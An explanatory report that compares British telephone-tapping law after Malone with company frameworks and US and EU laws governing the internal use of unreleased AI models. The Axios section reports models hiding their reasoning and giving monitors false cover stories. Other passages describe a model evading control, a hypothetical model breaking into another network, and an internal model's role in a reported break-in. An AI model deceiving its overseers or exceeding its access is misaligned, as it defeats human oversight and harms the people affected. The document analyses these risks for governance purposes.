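The government argued that metering did not interfere with anyone's rights, because the Post Office recorded only signals sent to itself and did not listen to conversations. The Court agreed that a telephone company may legitimately collect such information, and that metering therefore differs from interception. But it held that the numbers dialled are an integral part of a telephone call, so giving them to the police without the subscriber's consent interfered with private life and correspondence.

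As with tapping, the Court allowed Malone to complain about metering without proof that the police had metered his telephone, because he was presumably one of the people the practice could affect.

No law governed the Post Office's release of metering records to the police. The police could not compel it to produce the records without a subpoena, and the government had never used section 80 to demand them. But no law prevented the Post Office from helping when the police asked. It set its conditions for helping only by policy, which ministers had described in answers to Parliament. The Court found no legal rules on the subject "apart from the simple absence of prohibition", and held that metering also breached Article 8.

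This part of the judgment departs most clearly from Megarry's approach. He held that tapping was lawful because no law prohibited it. The European Court accepted that handing over the records was lawful in England for the same reason, but held that this did not make it "in accordance with the law" under the Convention. The Post Office's voluntary cooperation made no difference. However, the Post Office was a public corporation, and the complaint was about the supply of its records to the police, so the ruling does not by itself show that a private company needs legal authority for its own activities.

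### What the Court left undecided

Article 8 also requires an interference to be "necessary in a democratic society". The Court accepted that some power to tap telephones might be necessary against crime, and agreed with the White Paper that tapping had become indispensable for investigating serious offences. But it said that because secret powers are easy to abuse in individual cases, a system is acceptable only if it contains adequate guarantees against abuse. Malone argued that the British system lacked them. The Court did not decide this point because it had already found a breach.

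The European Court also declined, by sixteen votes to two, to rule on Article 13, which entitles people to an effective remedy when their rights are violated. The Commission had found a breach of this article too, by ten votes to one. The government had argued that anyone who suspected an improper tap could complain to the Home Secretary, who would cancel the warrant if the complaint was justified, and that no such complaint had ever proved well founded. This is weak evidence that the system made no mistakes, because the authorities never told people that their phones had been tapped. The two dissenting judges, Matscher and Pinheiro Farinha, objected that the Court had considered Article 13 in the very similar case about prisoners' letters and had given no reason for not doing so here.

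The Court postponed its decision on costs and compensation. Malone had asked for about £14,450 for his High Court costs, as well as his Strasbourg costs and moderate compensation. The two sides reached a friendly settlement in April 1985.

The French judge, Louis-Edmond Pettiti, voted with the majority on Article 8 but wanted the court to go further. In his concurring opinion he objected that the British system left tapping "within the sole discretion and under the sole control" of a minister. He believed that whoever orders a tap should not also check that it is lawful. He wrote that most European countries with laws on tapping gave the decision to a judge, and that even in espionage cases they usually involved a senior minister and a board of judges. The British practice of keeping intercepted material out of court made the problem worse, because judges never learned of the taps.

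Pettiti thought that even a clear and detailed statute might not satisfy Article 8 if it provided no judicial control. Because an innocent person cannot discover a secret tap and so cannot challenge it, he wanted a neutral body to check it instead. He also proposed that people the courts had cleared should have access to the recordings and a right to have them erased.

Pettiti did not answer the Birkett inquiry's objection that warrants might become easier to get if judges or magistrates could sign them. But his proposal for an independent check afterwards largely avoids that objection, because it would not increase the number of people who could sign a warrant. No other judge joined his opinion, and the majority neither accepted nor rejected it. Britain could therefore pass a statute that kept the Home Secretary's warrants without contradicting the Court's decision.

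## Who authorises the internal use of an unreleased AI model?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, senior executives decide whether staff may use an unreleased model, under safety frameworks that the companies wrote and can change. In June 2026 the US government began to control the release of some models in ways that resembled the Home Secretary's warrants, but its main concern was who outside the companies could use the models.

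### Anthropic

Anthropic describes its framework as voluntary. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model that the public can use. It covers an internally deployed model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose one of two kinds of risk, and that this risk significantly exceeds that of the models in an earlier report:

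- High-stakes misalignment: a model with wide access to sensitive systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- Automated research: models could do the work of large teams of human researchers, or dramatically speed it up.

A model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always counts.

If Anthropic identifies such a model between reports, it commits to publishing an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when Anthropic itself reaches a conclusion about the risk, and by then staff may have been using the model for some time. The test is also relative, so Anthropic need not publish an analysis of a dangerous model that is only about as dangerous as the last one it wrote about.

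Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions. Anthropic does not list these decisions, but they could include a decision to start using a model internally.

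The report must contain test results for each model, a description of the safeguards and an explanation of why the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic deployed a model internally between reports, it must explain in the next one how it reached that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. There is no fixed pass mark, and some of the judgements are difficult. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research it used at the time, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

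Anthropic promises a full outside review only when a model has crossed the current threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They receive the report after the executives have approved it and within a week of the board receiving it. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

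About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures. This is similar to part of Lord Diplock's job, although this reviewer does not consider whether Anthropic's decisions were good.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has two overlapping documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its own approach to the most serious risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union.

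Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI assesses three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A "High" rating means a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A "Critical" rating means the model creates a new kind of threat.

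The effect of a High rating on internal use depends on the ability being rated. In cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". In biology and chemistry, it requires tighter security and, before external deployment, safeguards against misuse. In self-improvement, it requires only tighter security, even though the ability to speed up AI research is especially relevant inside a developer. OpenAI treats a High rating in self-improvement as an early milestone, by which it should have made progress on the larger safety investments that a Critical rating would require. Its rule for a model rated Critical in any of the three areas is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

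OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the 2025 version's attention to misalignment during internal deployment, but objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

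OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. However, it covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve the model for further development and internal use, but must record why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. Outside experts contribute "as available and appropriate", so OpenAI can approve a model without them.

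OpenAI gave a model its first Critical rating, for cybersecurity, in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company had by then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and started on another version of its Preparedness Framework.

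Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. These documents would resemble the written application for a warrant, but they would apply to training, and OpenAI was still working on the rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, during which the company tests a model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour.

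Who does this work is also disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built around "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. Version 3.0, as described in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), has separate levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. Of the twelve companies it compares, METR also lists Google DeepMind among the eight with conditions for halting development.

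When Google DeepMind introduced this version in September 2025, it said it would extend its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models with advanced research abilities. In these reviews, which it had previously carried out before external launches, the company explains in detail how it has reduced the risks to a manageable level. As written, this commitment is closer to a check before internal use than Anthropic's 30-day rule is.

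### How the companies change their rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, any of several senior officials can propose a change to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the legal department manages the process. Material changes go to a board committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight". OpenAI has 30 days after a material change to publish it and the reasons for it, so a new rule can apply before the public sees it.

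Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The biggest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had previously promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to meet the industry standard alone.

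Anthropic's reason was that a single developer cannot keep the overall risk low. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also says it remains free to pause whenever it wants.

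The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic may be right about its competitors, but it decides for itself whether it has a lead. It also dropped the promise only two weeks after describing how hard it had become to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research.

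Some of the other changes tightened the policy and some relaxed it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. In July it promised to disclose every redaction in its public reports. But it also stopped giving unredacted reports to all regular staff and now guarantees them to only 200 employees, because some of the information is highly sensitive. In 2024 it admitted completing one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said that rushed tests were worse, which is plausible, but it was relaxing a deadline that it had set itself and missed.

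The Home Office had the same freedom when it widened its definition of serious crime. Whitelaw promised to announce any changes, as Anthropic has, but Anthropic has gone further by publishing its reasons and a full history of versions. Even so, anyone who relied on the old promise to pause is in much the same position as John Cox would have been if the Home Secretary had changed the criteria for warrants before tapping his telephone.

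### Outside reviews and the proposal for internal audit

Outsiders test some models before release, but not always before staff start using them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one AI company said that outsiders had completed tests for cyber-attack skills, scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) and situational awareness (such as recognising a test) before broad internal deployment. Another said that its external safety tests were finished only afterwards. These are only two answers, and both are the companies' own accounts.

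Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that outside checks mostly cover narrow technical matters, such as a model's dangerous abilities or a company's information security. They found little evidence that anyone checks whether companies comply with their own safety frameworks, and wrote that current external reviews largely leave out the risks of internal use before release.

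They proposed that developers set up an internal audit function, as listed companies and banks commonly do. Its head would propose a plan of audits and report directly to the board, not to the managers whose work the auditors examine. Auditors could look at three areas:

| What the auditors examine | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do tests for dangerous abilities reflect its real behaviour? | The most direct evidence of danger | Expensive, and soon out of date |
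| The systems around it | Do access controls and monitoring work for unreleased models? | Shows whether controls work in practice | Requires access to critical infrastructure |
| Governance | Who can approve a model, or override an objection? | Cheap, and stays valid for longer | Does not test the technology |

Gomez and colleagues favour combining an internal chief auditor with outside specialists. This would let the company limit who sees its most sensitive information while keeping the audit partly independent. They also note that major models were coming out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss about three. Checking unreleased models directly may be impractical because they change so quickly.

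Unlike Lord Diplock, who saw only warrants, an auditor with good computer logs could discover that someone had used a model without approval. Anthropic aims to keep central logs of all critical development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff or models. However, an internal auditor would report to the company's own board and might publish nothing.

### What employees told Axios

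The companies' rules depend on executives' good judgement and on reliable evidence from tests. In November 2026 some employees doubted both. Several told Mills, the Axios reporter, that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. Researchers and other employees who knew what releasing the models could mean feared that executives would put profit before safety.

Her sources also said the strongest internal models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Developers have often relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch dangerous behaviour. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, a model could pass a test by deceiving the testers, and the executives would then approve it on bad evidence.

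Mills did not name her sources, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a journalist. But she had many sources, and they disagreed about the solution, which makes a coordinated story less likely. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

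Mills adds that companies could keep their strongest models internal and still sell products built with them. The public would then have no direct access to the models, and rules triggered by a model's release would not apply.

### The company rules beside a Home Office warrant

The table compares the 1980 warrant procedure with the two companies' frameworks. The OpenAI column mainly follows the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers only some internal models.

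| Feature | Home Office warrant | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written application | Yes, before the tap except in great urgency | Looser: a published analysis, which can follow internal use | Similar: a written justification, though its timing is unclear |
| Stated criteria | Serious crime, other methods inadequate, likely arrest and conviction | Looser: benefits must justify the risks | Mixed: detailed danger ratings, but "acceptable" risk is a judgement |
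| Named approver | The Home Secretary | Similar: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Looser: "Leadership" |
| Time limit | Two months at first | Looser: none | Looser: none |
| Renewal | Monthly, by the Home Secretary | Looser: later Risk Reports review some decisions | Looser: a decision every six months on whether to update reports on its most capable models |
| Record | A confidential file | Stricter: a public report with redactions, and a full version for at least 200 staff | Unknown for models that stay internal |
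| Outside reviewer | Lord Diplock, continuously | Looser on decisions: required only in limited cases; yearly on procedure | Looser: optional |
| Published counts | Yes, but rarely | No commitment to publish any | No commitment to publish any |

The biggest difference is how much use each approval covers. A telephone warrant covered one person's line, but once a company approves a model, many employees and software agents may use it for all kinds of work. The approver therefore knows much less about what will be done. Checking every task in advance would hardly be practical, so developers rely on monitoring.

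Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, including to someone who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board receives an update on these reports every quarter. This protection could matter more than any signature authorising a model's use, because a company's employees are likely to know about misuse long before outsiders do. John Cox's case similarly rested on the evidence of a former MI5 officer.

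### Does the government authorise anything?

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos Preview model widely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* emphasised that this was the company's own choice, since no regulator could have required it and no government could have stopped a release. State laws in California and New York require developers to disclose information but give regulators no power to halt deployment. Two months later, the federal government did stop a release. The Associated Press article *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) described three federal interventions that June.

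The broadest was an executive order that President Trump signed early in the month. It provided for a framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before their public release. Participation is voluntary, and the government had not finished the framework by 26 June. The order is a presidential instruction to the executive branch, so it did not itself create a statutory licence for AI models.

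The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic was much more forceful. Within days of announcing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic took both models offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. O'Brien does not name the statute behind the directive. The most likely legal basis is US export controls, because the Commerce Department administers them and they can restrict foreigners' access to technology. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations. Fable 5 remained unavailable that day, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer version.

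At the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved, about 20 at first. O'Brien reports no legal order behind the request. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold, that the arrangement was temporary and that this kind of government approval should not become the long-term default.

These restrictions did not become a lasting ban on new releases. By November, the public could use newer models from both companies, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

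The treatment of GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to a warrant, because officials approved individual users. Like the British warrants after 1937, it rested on policy rather than a new statute, but by 1980 the Home Office had at least published its criteria. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was choosing companies' customers with "No law. No process. No oversight." Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action against Fable 5. He had reviewed an analysis of research on the model and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose.

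None of the three measures created a general check on internal deployment. A company can avoid the 30-day review by never releasing a model, and the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol applied to customers. The directive on foreign nationals may have restricted who could use the models inside Anthropic, but O'Brien does not report whether it covered the company's own foreign employees. Even if it did, it would not have controlled what the remaining staff did with the models.

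Just Security proposed giving regulators the power to test a model and block its deployment if the risks were unacceptable. Regulators would use this power only when a developer wanted to make the model broadly available, so a company would still not need their approval to use it internally.

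## Which laws apply to a model that is never released?

Most laws on frontier AI impose their main duties when a model is released, so many of those duties do not apply to a model that never leaves the company. California seems to have the only statute in force that expressly regulates internal use. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act may also cover internal use, but its text can be read either way.

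### Whom California's law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model", which is a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

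Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless it does so mainly for evaluation. Giving a model only to its own staff does not count. The law's fullest public disclosure is a "transparency report", which includes the results of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A developer must publish one only when it deploys a new model, so it never has to publish one for a model that stays inside the company.

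The threshold of 10^26 operations may leave out more models than the Legislature expected. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 stayed within that threshold. As *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out, the disclosed figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is comparable with the Act's threshold. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. The disclosure also covered only released models, and unreleased ones may be larger.

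A company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, but its duties on internal use cover only its "frontier models". A model below the threshold is therefore exempt from those duties, even if it is among the most capable in the world. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition, but it cannot change the definition itself.

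### What California requires for internal use

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", which is the statutory name for a company safety framework. The framework has to cover ten subjects, three of which directly concern internal models:

- how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally"
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that training adjusts, from theft and tampering
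- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make or release a weapon such as a biological one, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

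The Act requires the company to describe its approach to all of this and then follow what it has written, but it sets no minimum standard. Each large developer therefore has at least one document with legal force. OpenAI, for example, uses its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets California's requirements, so a breach of that framework could lead to a penalty. Promises that a company makes only in a separate, voluntary policy do not have the same legal force, although the Act does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

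A company can change its framework without anyone's approval. It must publish a material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

Second, a large developer must send a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state agency that prepares for disasters. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to the office in writing. Cal OES's web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal for these summaries and for incident reports.

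The word "any" leaves the developer with a good deal of control. The Act does not specify how often or how thoroughly the developer must assess an internal model, so the summaries can be only as informative as the assessments that the developer's own framework requires.

The office must restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The office must review reports of critical safety incidents, but the Act does not require it to review the summaries. The Act allows the office and the Attorney General to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but it does not mention passing on the summaries. From 2027 the office must write an annual anonymised report on incidents. No similar report will cover ordinary internal use, so legislators may learn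 little about how their law is working.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The Act defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
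- a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the last of these covers a near miss. If an internal model broke into another company's network and copied its files, causing $20 million in damage but no injuries, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way described. Even then, the developer would be the first to judge whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

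A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million for each violation. Since a large developer must have annual revenue above $500 million, that maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of its revenue for a year. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers.

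Whistleblower protections could be more useful to the authorities than the fines. A developer may not punish employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents for reasonably reporting a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. These provisions cover general-purpose models of any size, so they can apply to some internal models that the 10^26 threshold excludes from the rest of the Act.

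### What the Legislature removed

SB 53 was stricter in earlier drafts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, lists the changes the bill's supporters had made to meet opposition. They removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and required the confidential summaries instead. They also dropped independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and narrowed some kinds of critical incident to those that cause actual harm.

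The committee called the result a "very light-touch approach". SB 53 followed Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of a broader bill, SB 1047, so a stricter version might well have failed too. Anthropic supported SB 53. Two groups that represent technology companies, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

The Legislature justified the secrecy by saying that reports about internal use might contain information that could threaten public safety. That concern is reasonable for a description of how to defeat a company's security, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the whole assessment, because the Act already lets developers protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety by redacting the documents they publish. Anthropic publishes redacted Risk Reports that cover some internal models, so a public version is at least possible.

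### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, but the state replaced its text before it took effect. The original version was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the date Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1424* (2026) still lists. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026). The New York Legislature's *A. 9449* repealed that version and substituted one modelled closely on SB 53. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

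The definitions of a frontier model, deployment, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident are the same as California's in substance. So are the subjects that a framework must cover. But New York differs in several ways that matter for internal models:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Summaries of internal-use assessments | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office has agreed to |
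| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | Large developers must file a statement and renew it every two years |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | None in the Act |
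| Models covered | No geographical limit in the definition | Only those developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |

The 72-hour deadline is shorter and also harder to delay. A developer cannot postpone it by putting off a formal conclusion, because the time also runs from when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief. New York's office may forward the internal-use summaries to other government bodies, but the summaries remain confidential. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the Act.

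A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current registration statement. The statement identifies the company, its owners, its offices and its contacts, but need not list its models. Unlike a licensing authority, the office does not decide whether any of those models is safe enough to use.

The office can strengthen the system to some extent without a new Act. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), it may make rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Its capacity to do so is still small. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time hire in September. Registration opened in November, and the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November, according to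 EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and New York's as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) identifies the Illinois law as SB 315 and gives 2027 as its starting year.

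### Federal and British law

Congress does not appear to have passed a law on the internal use of frontier models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Kwon and Casper discuss, is only a bill, and President Trump's June 2026 order provided for a voluntary federal review before public release.

More general federal laws still apply inside an AI company. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for instance, makes it a crime to break into computers. But its main offences depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are hard to apply to a model that attacks a network when no employee wanted it to. Federal law could also weaken the state rules, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

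The United Kingdom does not appear to have a statute on frontier AI either. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models by agreement with developers. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits hacking, and data protection law applies if staff use a model on personal data. The broadest duty may be in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people they don't employ, as far as reasonably practicable, from risks to health or safety that their business creates. In principle, this duty could cover dangerous work with an internal model. That would be a novel use of a law written with factories and building sites in mind, and the Act gives no specific guidance on when a model is safe to use.

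### How the EU AI Act might cover internal use

The AI Act distinguishes between a general-purpose AI model and an AI system. A system adds the parts that make a model useful, such as an interface, tools and permission to act on other software. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, finds four routes by which Article 2(1) could cover a system that only a developer's staff use:

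- The developer puts the system into service. Article 3(11) defines this to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
- The developer places it on the market, the EU's term for first making a product available in the Union. This requires a commercial activity but not a sale, so a company's own business might count.
- Someone established or located in the Union uses the system. This could cover an employee in a Californian company's Paris office.
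- Someone in the Union uses the system's output. A developer might run a model in California and send its research results to Paris.

The "own use" wording gives the clearest support for applying the law to internal use. Pistillo accepts that calling internal use "placing on the market" stretches the phrase's ordinary meaning, and that it is uncertain how courts will interpret "in the Union".

Covering the system would not achieve much by itself. The Act's heaviest duties for systems concern high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and an agent that writes research code would probably not qualify. The more relevant duties fall on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate and secure the models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations.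 This is a tenth of California's threshold, so many models below California's threshold would be above the EU's.

Article 2(1) applies to systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service, but to general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Pistillo uses recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, to bring in models used internally. Under that recital, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". This would cover most internal deployment, because staff can do little with a model that has no interface or tools.

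It would also avoid the odd result that the Act could regulate a company's internal systems containing weak, specialised models without applying the duties designed for the most capable models.

### The case for leaving internal models out

Developers can point to three exclusions in the Act's articles. Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a developer specifically builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

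The first two depend on when a model is placed on the market or its system enters service. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, they protect work done before staff start using the model, but not the use itself.

The exception for scientific research is harder to define. Recital 25 limits it by keeping other systems within the Act even if people use them for research, and by treating "product-oriented" research separately. Pistillo compares this with the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes scientific research under controlled conditions, using less than a tonne of a substance a year, from research to develop products. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it would be exempt, while a system used to improve the next commercial model would not.

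Size is a poor test of whether research is scientific, as Pistillo acknowledges with the example of the Large Hadron Collider. Under EU data protection law, scientific research is also interpreted broadly and includes privately funded work and technological development. An AI company could use these points to defend a large internal system for mathematics. It would have more difficulty defending a general coding agent, because it is hard to argue that research is the "sole purpose" of a system that also helps to build products.

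A developer's best argument may be another sentence in recital 97, which describes some internal deployment almost exactly. The sentence, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote, says that duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

The sentence helps a company less if its products depend on the model's work. OpenAI's researchers rely so heavily on coding agents that the company could hardly call the agents inessential to what it sells. But released models may do much of that work, and OpenAI could also argue that its staff would have built the same products without a particular internal model, only more slowly.

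Both sides therefore rely on recital 97, which can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. The wording of Article 2(1) would favour the developer if a court gave the recital little weight, but the case for coverage would be stronger if the court emphasised the Act's purpose. Coverage seems the better reading for a model that employees in the Union use for product development. The argument is much weaker for a model used only in California, since every ground for coverage in Article 2(1) requires some connection with the Union.

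Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because it is kept in-house. Andrš was responding to OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in.

### The Code of Practice and the Commission's powers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how providers that sign it can meet their duties. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing or using the model only if those risks are acceptable. As written, that condition makes the Code stricter than SB 53. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk.

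However, each company defines its own risk levels and decides how much risk it will accept. The Code also cannot extend the Act to models the Act doesn't cover. A detailed Model Report, with evaluation results and a description of how the company uses the model, is due when the provider places the model on the market. According to Kwon and Casper, for a model that stays internal, the authorities would mainly receive the company's general safety framework and reports of any serious incidents.

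Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask for access to it, including its source code. It can require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict a model's availability on the market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

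These powers are much greater than California's. An order to withdraw a model from the market would have little effect if the company had never sold it, but an order to reduce the risk could affect how staff used it. The Commission would first have to know that the model existed and establish that the Act covered it. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model meets the systemic-risk threshold, or when they learn that it will, but a company that believes its internal model is outside the Act would see no reason to notify it.

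### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws: ambiguous scope, fixed compliance criteria for systems that keep changing, and unequal information between companies and regulators.

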